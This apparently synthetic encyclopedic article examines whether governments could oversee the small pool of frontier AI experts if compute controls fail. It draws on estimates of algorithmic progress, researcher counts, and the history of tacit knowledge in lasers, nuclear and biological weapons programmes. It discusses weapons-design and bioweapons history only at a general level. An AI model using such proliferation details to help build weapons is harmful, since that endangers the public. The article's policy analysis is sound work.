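# Oversight of scarce AI expertise as a substitute for control of computing power

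## Why people are proposed as a control point when compute may not be one

Oversight of AI expertise is a proposed form of AI governance in which one or more governments would keep track of the people able to design and train the most capable AI systems, and might restrict where those people work and what they work on. It is mostly proposed as a supplement to control of computing power, or as a substitute for it. Computing power, usually shortened to "compute" in AI policy writing, means the operations used to train, test and run an AI system, or the chips that perform them. Governments have some control over compute today, and the United States has used it to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The case for overseeing people rests on the possibility that this control will weaken.

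### What makes compute governable

An AI system has three technical inputs: data, which a model learns from; algorithms, the procedures by which it learns; and compute, which carries out those procedures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds talent as a secondary input, because people act through the other three by gathering the data, writing the algorithms and running the training. People also originate algorithmic insights, which are ideas about how to design or train a model to get more capability from the same compute.

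A chokepoint is an input that is scarce, visible and held by few people or organizations, so whoever controls it controls the technology. Sastry and colleagues judged compute the best candidate because it has four properties.

Computing power is detectable. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Computing power is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same chip's full output at once. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, as TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

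Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy a published paper at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

They also listed algorithmic progress among the limits of their own approach. Heim discussed the problem at length in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a GPT-4-era interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to an estimate in the programme's summary, within a decade or two a home computer would be able to do training that had once required a specialised supercomputer.

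### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute each year, and published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3× to about 60×. That range is wide enough to change the policy conclusion, because a thousandfold reduction would take a little over six years at 3× a year, about two and a half years at 16×, and less than two at 60×.

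The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute requirement halved roughly every eight months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, cites it alongside two similar figures: a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware.

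The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. At each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new low for training compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57× a year, and the median gives 16×.

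Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Scher's figure also covers the later stages, where developers have recently found large gains. It also measures how fast followers reach a level that another developer has already reached, which is easier because they know that level is possible and can train on the first model's outputs.

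Catch-up is the rate that matters for proliferation, because it determines how soon small groups can reach a dangerous capability. But one reader of Scher's post pointed out that where followers depend on the leader's outputs, someone must first have used the larger amount of compute, so controls on that first project would hold the followers back too.

The 60× figure is shaky because slopes at individual score levels ranged from about 2× to nearly 30,000× a year. Scher expected a lower figure for the following year, about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A critic in the comments said that newer models' scores may partly reflect tuning for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use. But the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over a year at one score level.

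*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain. If so, the people who prepare training data also matter, and overseeing only algorithm designers would miss them.

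According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. The comparison also favors DeepSeek because Llama, according to Scher's critic, is widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency by using more compute.

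### How much compute the research itself needs

Limits on compute might slow this trend indirectly if researchers need large clusters to discover efficiency gains. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the total operations its experiments used and the speed of the hardware. A cap of eight H100 chips, the number in a single server, would have left about half of the innovations possible. So would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

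Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He may have underestimated the compute needed to develop an innovation, because his method misses failed experiments, which papers leave out, and work that closed laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic did not publish. He may also have overestimated it, because researchers under a cap would economise. The compute needed is also rising each year, by about 2.5× in operations and 2.1× in hardware speed. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap well below the size of today's frontier clusters would start to constrain research.

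Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to think that small clusters are less useful than Barnett's count implies. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. Across a range of sizes, they then compared the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models.

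The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a more demanding one, and to an extrapolated 352× at 2023 training budgets. The switch to the Transformer, together with a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, accounts for 88% of the reconstructed gains on a logarithmic scale.

On these numbers, a developer confined to very small training runs has seen perhaps a 20-fold gain from algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in hardware. Such a developer would also struggle to tell which ideas are important. But the study extrapolates a long way, since the largest Transformer in its experiments had 29 million parameters, and it leaves out reasoning training and everything else after 2023.

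The two results are compatible, as the Transformer shows. According to Barnett's catalogue, the Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight P100 chips, which has about one per cent of the speed of eight H100s. No plausible cap on compute would have kept them from the idea, but a strict one would have made it hard for anyone to learn how good it was. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that a cluster large enough for half of Barnett's innovations is small enough to be practically undetectable, while researchers who want to prove an idea at scale need more hardware and are easier to detect. Compute controls therefore work late, when an idea is being tested at scale, and any earlier control would have to work through the people who have the idea.

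### The brain-like AI scenario

These measurements all concern language models, but Byrnes expects the decisive system to be something else. His June 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, is the strongest statement of the scenario in which compute control fails completely.

He holds that language models will never reach fully general intelligence, but that a different method, closer to the way the human brain learns, eventually will. His evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system with a design compact enough to fit in the genome. People went from farming to rocketry without any change to that design. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so he argues that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

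Byrnes guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough both to train a human-level AI of this kind from scratch and to run it. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models were using in 2022. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only slightly. He also thinks it would take very little work, between zero and 30 person-years, to get from the first impressive version to superintelligence.

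The essay does not defend the graphics-card figure, which rests on the writer's interpretation of what computations the brain performs and has no experimental support. A less extreme assumption still gives a worryingly low cost. One commenter on the essay estimated the computation of a human lifetime at roughly 3×10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later.

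In this scenario, the bottleneck is a scattered set of researchers who build toy models and post their papers and code online. Byrnes calls regulating that activity "a hell of an ask" and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing. Even if it were feasible, overseeing the researchers could only help before they published.

The main objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that a weaker version of the new method would come first. Early brain-like systems might need a thousand times more compute than a brain does, so developers would get them working on the largest clusters available. The commenter predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Compute controls would then apply to the new method while it still ran in data centres,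 where they work best.

Byrnes answered that a brain-like system with an essential part missing could do only what language models can already do, and so would look unimpressive until it was almost finished. The central disagreement is whether half of the brain's algorithm would be useful. The reply cites Go and chess programs, which took years to pass through the human range. Their history favours gradual progress, but it is weak evidence about a method nobody has found. If Byrnes is right, a policy built on compute alone would fail completely.

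### Scoring people on the same properties

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists some 400 open questions, including what levers other than compute and security exist to control AI development. Human experts are an obvious candidate. Scher considered this option a year later and noted that few people can advance the frontier of AI, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Many of the 28 verification methods in his 2026 catalogue act on people directly, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and monitoring software on researchers' work devices.

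Sastry and colleagues had already rated talent on their four properties. The table gives their ratings for three of the inputs, and the last column shows how well supported the talent rating is.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Talent | Standing of the talent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Medium | To be tested: can an authority find and list the people who matter? |
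| Excludability | High | Low | Medium | To be tested: does keeping a person out of a project keep the skill out? |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low | Reasonably supported: citation counts and similar measures are poor guides to ability |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Medium | To be tested: how few people and employers hold the skill? |

Talent rates below compute on every property. If controlling compute stops working, however, the relevant comparison is with algorithms, and talent rates above them on the first two properties because researchers, unlike ideas, have employers and passports. The rating for excludability depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people use but have not written down. Where a published paper is enough to reproduce a result, removing its author from a project achieves little. Sastry and colleagues add that privacy and freedom of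 association and thought rightly constrain what governments may do to people, outside special cases such as visas.

Governments have five main instruments. Travel and residence controls determine where experts may live and which borders they may cross. Registration puts researchers and their projects on an official list, which inspectors can compare with the work under way. Vetting reserves the most sensitive work for people with a security clearance, which is an official decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to secret information of a given level. Export rules on knowledge can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as a shipment to that person's country, even if it happens within a single laboratory. Redirection programmes pay experts in a dangerous field to do civilian or other approved work. All of these except export rules, which apply to the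 technology, require someone to decide first who counts as an expert.

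## How many people can build frontier general AI, and where they work

Published estimates of the number of people who can build frontier AI run from about 100 to tens of millions, mostly because they count different groups. Few people could lead the training of a frontier model, several thousand work on such models, and millions know enough to train a small one. A government that wanted to oversee expertise would have to choose which of these groups to cover, and that choice would determine how intrusive the scheme was and how many capable people it missed.

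### From about 100 people to tens of millions

The smallest figures are guesses by people in the industry. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, published by The Verge in August 2025, David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to train a frontier model at "probably sub-150". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable to a project that already had enough of the first group. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay for Brookings, gives a lower number, "maybe 100", which an unnamed technologist once told the writer, and adds that the number has since grown. Neither estimate comes with a list of names or a method, and Luan gave his just after defending what companies pay for such people.

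Luan was judging whom to trust with very expensive hardware, and few people have had the chance to learn to run it. Experts are therefore scarce partly because compute is scarce. If frontier training became cheap, more people could practise it, and the group would grow just as governments began to rely on it being small.

The next figure up is about 5,000, for the technical staff of the top AI companies. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. They counted 2,708 credited contributors across six models: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI,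 which publish too little for their contributors to be counted.

Credit lists are a rough guide to staff, because they can include people who have left and omit researchers on other projects. Scher and colleagues also say a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development, but the only evidence they cite is Luan's interview.

If the short Chinese lists are roughly complete, a team of fewer than 200 people can build a model near the frontier. That is less than 4% of a pool of 5,000, so a scheme that kept 96% of the pool in approved jobs could still leave enough people for one such team, though they would need the right mix of skills and a way to find each other.

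Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people might contribute to frontier research, but this estimate does not come from a count. The closest thing to a count is attendance at the top AI conferences, which Scher and colleagues put at about 70,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of about 101,000 for 16 conferences in 2025. Someone who attends three conferences is counted three times in these totals, and most attendees have never worked on a frontier model.

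A broader definition makes the pool too large to manage. Stanford HAI also reports data from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI authors and inventors by their papers, datasets and models. Zeki counts 220,520 such people in the United States and about 520,000 across the 21 countries shown, which do not include China.

Scher and colleagues count roughly a million employees at AI hardware companies, but that includes all staff at firms such as Samsung and Huawei, and the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. They also cite 47 million professional software developers, too many for any authority to monitor usefully. These developers matter as a source of newcomers, because Luan said in an interview that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier.

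### Employers, cities and countries

Frontier work is concentrated in a few companies. Google accounts for 42% of the 2,708 credited contributors, and the three American developers together account for 80%. Adding Anthropic and xAI would raise the American share.

Evidence on cities is thinner. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that most frontier labs have their headquarters in California. Headquarters are an imperfect guide to where staff work, but older data on leading academic authors also point to California. *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 217 such authors with US affiliations who published from 2010 to 2021. Google, the University of California and Stanford employed 35% of those whose affiliation was clear, and ten institutions employed 62%.

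The best country-level series comes from MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submissions, and used the country of their first degree as a proxy for origin. The table combines MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) with figures from the same project in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* and Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*.

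| Group | Share in 2019 | Share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All top authors: work at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| All top authors: work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| All top authors: first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| All top authors: first degree from the US | 20% | 18% |
| Authors at US institutions: first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| Authors at US institutions: first degree from the US | 31% | 37% |

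The United States and China together employed 70% of these authors in both 2019 and 2022. An oversight scheme run by both countries would therefore have kept the same coverage, while one run by the United States alone would have lost almost a third of its coverage. However, these figures cover only conference authors, and closed labs publish little of their work.

The method also leaves nationality and jurisdiction unclear. Brookings notes that a Chinese student who takes a first degree at Berkeley counts as American. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* records both where a researcher works and where the employer has its headquarters, so a Tencent researcher in the United States is listed under the United States by workplace and China by headquarters. A real register would also have to choose between workplace and headquarters.

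Information about who works inside the labs is limited. When Meta unveiled its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, it named 11 researchers joining it. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times report reposted by Low (2025). They were star hires, so their backgrounds may not match those of ordinary staff. But foreign researchers are also common among those entering the field, with non-citizens making up nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates in the United States, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025).

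### The shares quoted in the vetting debate

Just Security uses three percentages to argue that American labs should vet their foreign staff and keep employing them. The first, that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated, matches CSET's finding, which covers the 217 authors above. About 74% of them worked mainly at universities while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022, so the figure is weak evidence about who works at OpenAI or Anthropic today. It also doesn't measure citizenship, because it includes anyone who took a degree abroad.

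The other two figures are the 38% of researchers at leading 2024 conferences who took their first degree in China and the 72% of China-educated researchers who now work in the United States. Both appear on a page labelled Version 3.0 of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is on a different website from the 2023 edition.

That page is probably unreliable. It shows the China-educated share rising from 27% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but MacroPolo put it at 47% in 2022. It says 16% of China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang, one of whom worked on the original tracker, give 37%. It also claims to have identified every author on some 9,000 papers, but counts only 4,622 people.

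Other pages on the site add to the doubt. *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* (Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot, 2020) supposedly reported in June 2020 on a conference held in 2024. Another page under MacroPolo's name gives 72% as the share of those who *leave* China, which is a different quantity.

In the original data, 38% is the share of top authors *at US institutions* in 2022 who had a first degree from China. The figure that should be compared with the 72% can be estimated from the table. In 2022, 42% of top authors worked in the United States and 38% of those were China-educated, so China-educated authors working in the United States made up about 16% of all top authors. China-educated authors in all countries made up 47%, so about a third of them worked in the United States. The same calculation for 2019 gives 55%, close to the 56% that Sheehan and Zhuang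 report.

Just Security's broader point still holds, because American institutions do depend heavily on Chinese graduates. But by 2022 American rules probably applied to far fewer than 72% of the world's China-educated researchers.

### Movement and growth

Researchers who have settled in the United States rarely leave. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 China-educated researchers who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions six years later, a loss of about 2.3% a year. Ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three elsewhere.

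Even a departure rate of 2.3% can matter, because those who left were unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, the near-frontier lab that makes the Kimi models.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The underlying chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the drop could come from people leaving. Stanford HAI's full report gives a twelve-month average of 26 in 2025, down from 324.6 in 2022. If those are people per month, net migration in 2025 added only about 312 people, or 0.14% of the American pool.

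Moves between employers are more frequent and harder to measure. Many of the 87 who stayed had switched from universities to companies. Luan worked at OpenAI and Google, ran the start-up Adept, joined Amazon and left in 2026, as CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* reported. Most of Adept's technical team had gone to Amazon with him. In such deals, the buyer typically pays a licensing fee and hires the core team while the start-up continues to exist, so a register of companies would still list it after its experts had gone.

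Staff also leave to found competitors, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. These cases show that departures matter, but not what share of any lab's staff leaves each year.

Estimates of growth in frontier AI staff depend on the proxy. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 23% a year. AI publications of all kinds grew by only 6.3% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Neither rate directly measures growth in frontier staff, but together they give a plausible range.

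### How quickly a list goes out of date

Suppose an authority lists all 5,000 technical staff of the frontier companies today and never updates the list. Each year, the number of people who join the pool is a share *e* of its size at the start of the year, and a share *x* leaves. After three years the pool holds 5,000 × (1 + *e* − *x*)³ people, of whom 5,000 × (1 − *x*)³ were on the original list. The rates below are assumptions, chosen so that net growth of 5%, 15% and 25% roughly covers the range from the growth rate of publications to that of NeurIPS papers.

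| Case | Yearly entry | Yearly exit | Pool after three years | Listed people who have left | Current pool missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 5,788 | 14% | 26% |
| Middle | 25% | 10% | 7,604 | 27% | 52% |
| Fast | 40% | 15% | 9,766 | 39% | 69% |

In the middle case, the list still includes 3,645 people who belong on it but omits 3,959 others who should be on it. If a fifth of those who remain change employer each year, the list has the right employer for only about 1,870 people, a quarter of the current pool.

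Missing newcomers is a more serious error than still listing people who have left, because people who leave a frontier company keep their skills and an authority would probably want to keep watching them. Frequent updates help, but in the middle case a list updated yearly would still miss 22% of the pool just before each update. Continuous reporting by employers would work better, at least for people whose employers are willing to report them.

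### The pool for brain-like AI

All these counts are based on people who build today's models. If the decisive advance were brain-like AI, a job at a frontier company would be weak evidence that someone could build it. The most likely candidates would come from neuroscience and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and many would work outside the large companies. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, so a register of company staff would leave out most of the people who publish.

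The relevant group could also be very small. Scher and colleagues concede that work on alternative approaches might need only a few researchers and common hardware, and their draft leaves room to restrict research on brain-inspired AI. Scher treats rogue academics and poorly funded researchers as a separate threat from states and established companies. He expects these researchers to make progress slowly or through a new approach, if at all.

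Reinforcement learning researchers would be easier to find. In his interview with The Verge, Luan credited the students of Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had joined Amazon, with creating most of the reinforcement learning algorithms that work well today. Luan was praising a colleague, but if he is even roughly right, academic supervision records would lead to many of the central people.

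Nobody has built a working brain-like system, so there is no list of contributors, and an authority would have to guess from research topics which neuroscientists might help build one. If it watched every laboratory in the field, most of the people it watched would never contribute, but if it waited for a striking result, the researchers might already have published the method.

A list of staff at frontier AI companies would be more useful if brain-like AI arrived gradually. If early versions needed large clusters, as the critic of Byrnes's scenario expects, their inventors would have to go to the companies that own the hardware. Staff there would then take up the method, so the list would include many of the people able to build brain-like AI. If Byrnes is right that a gaming graphics card would be enough, a handful of people could build it before any authority had a reason to list them.

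## What lasers and weapons programmes show about unwritten skill

The case for overseeing experts depends heavily on their tacit knowledge. The sociologist of science Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have such knowledge. Dennis quotes Polanyi's summary, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

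*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives a fuller definition by two Edinburgh social scientists, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so documents can carry it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can. That uncertainty matters for oversight because if experts could write something down but have not bothered, or have chosen not to, the barrier lasts only until one of them does.

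### Bodily skill, judgement and team knowledge

Bodily skill is what people do with their hands, often without noticing. Nature describes Western researchers trying to match a Russian group's results with an apparatus that used a greased thread. They struggled for years with various lubricants before realising that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

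Judgement is knowing what to try next and which result to believe. An experienced experimenter can look at a machine that doesn't work and make a good guess about which part to change.

Team knowledge is spread across a group, so no member has all of it. Collins argued in a 2010 book that much tacit knowledge is collective in this way. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, gives the example of craft knowledge that laboratories sometimes cannot pass on without exchanging staff.

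People who change employers take their physical skills and judgement with them, but only a fragment of what their team knew. Overseers relying on a register of individuals could therefore overestimate the danger of one departure and underestimate the danger of a group leaving together, as when most of Adept's technical team went to Amazon.

### Copying the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their staff, and later staff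 at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins mapped, four involved someone moving for a longer stay. The teacher also needed to have built a laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

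Instructions fell short partly because the builders themselves did not know which details were important. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw, only because of his earlier experience, that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Instructions could also be too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found such precision impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

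Scientists also withheld information deliberately. Early articles served mainly to claim priority, and scientists who received visitors would answer questions without volunteering anything. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Much of what these scientists held back could have gone into a paper. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from a later article that gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but it had started by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

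The study is better evidence about how skill spreads than about how long anyone can withhold it. Seven British laboratories had a TEA laser or were working on one only eighteen months after the announcement. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Collins admits that the case suited his argument unusually well, because the device was experimental and the field was so new that few of the scientists could have learned the craft as students.

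### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that if design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Textbooks and diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original process of invention. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, suggests that design would have to stop for about two generations.

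Their historical evidence begins with Los Alamos, the wartime American bomb laboratory, whose founders badly underestimated the work. The first plan, from 1942, was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had also taken on purifying plutonium.

Much of the growth came from engineering that physicists had expected to be simple. They thought the military could supply a gun to fire one piece of fissile material into another, but no existing gun met the requirements, and Los Alamos had to design its own. The gun design then proved unworkable for plutonium, because plutonium from reactors gave off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would have started too early. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which a shock wave from surrounding explosives compresses the plutonium. This was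 a problem in fluid dynamics, which the nuclear physicists knew less well. They reportedly got most of their intuitive understanding of it from talking to one British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the designers were emphatic that simulation programs of up to a million lines did not remove the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, fewer than the number of people David Luan would trust to train a frontier AI model. The interviews are weaker evidence than the history, since designers have an interest in believing that software can't replace them.

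The last part of the argument is about countries that tried to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design that the United States tested the next month. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it, and the British design ended up significantly different from the American one.

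These delays cannot be attributed to missing skill alone, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledge that a new programme would know from earlier ones how hard the task was, and could recruit people with relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons. They also could not rule out that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Scholars of disarmament still use the idea, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the conditions for making disarmament hard to reverse.

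### The Nth Country Experiment

Thirty years before that argument appeared, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how far beginners could get without experienced designers to teach them. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected what the US government has released about the test.

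The name referred to the unknown number of countries that might follow the existing nuclear powers. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression would give away an expert's judgement of whether an idea was right.

The physicists chose a plutonium implosion weapon over the easier uranium gun, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, eventually told them that the bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

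This result is strong evidence against any version of uninvention in which lost design judgement is the main barrier. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of publications on shock waves, explosives and reactors. Los Alamos had lacked these advantages, but any later newcomer would have them too. Frank doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded, because these were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. But a quarter of a country's physics PhDs is still far more people than a few dozen weapons designers.

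The experiment did not test whether a country could obtain the materials, build the bomb or make it explode. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium, explosives plants, workshops and a bunker for measurements. An appendix to their report estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. Nobody machined a component, and the "test" of April 1967 was hypothetical. The physicists also worked inside a weapons laboratory, with its computers and unclassified library, and they recorded possible security leaks they came across there. They considered their own design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

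Much of the unexpected work at Los Alamos was on things that the experiment left out, such as vacuum furnaces, crucibles, and cameras fast enough to record an implosion. The two bodies of evidence are consistent if able beginners can design a fission bomb on paper but need skills to build one that they can only get from practice or from other people.

### Bioweapons programmes with money and documents

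Biological weapons need no reactor or enrichment plant, so any barrier to making them is more likely to be skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that skill and organisation matter more than money, materials or documents. Her cases include the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult. Aum had equipment, trained scientists and access to the scientific literature, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s killed nobody.

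Her explanation is that living organisms respond to small differences in handling, so a protocol that works in one laboratory may fail in another. She adds that programmes often damaged their own know-how by breaking up teams or keeping them apart for secrecy. However, Aum is an imperfect example of missing tacit knowledge, because it used a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, a mistake that better reading could have prevented.

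Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, gives documents much more weight. Tucker warned that former Soviet scientists might sell detailed "cookbooks" that would greatly help a country that wanted its own arsenal. He named no country that had succeeded with one, and his most striking example was instead a newspaper claim that Iran had jumped from basic research to production by hiring Russian experts. The same worry led the United States to spend more than $1.2 billion from 1991 to 2008 to stop weapons expertise spreading from the former Soviet states, according to Weiner's *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011).

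The Soviet programme learned to make biological weapons, but it employed about 70,000 scientists and technicians, according to a former deputy director of Biopreparat, its nominally civilian branch. Most did not have doctorates, and technicians also learned sensitive details about virulent strains and the design of bomblets. A list of leading scientists would have missed most of the people who knew something useful.

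### Novices with language models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could acquire laboratory skill without a human teacher. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no protocols. Half could use the internet but not language models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

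Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The group with models made somewhat more partial progress, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. An analysis devised after the trial estimated that the models increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold on average, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

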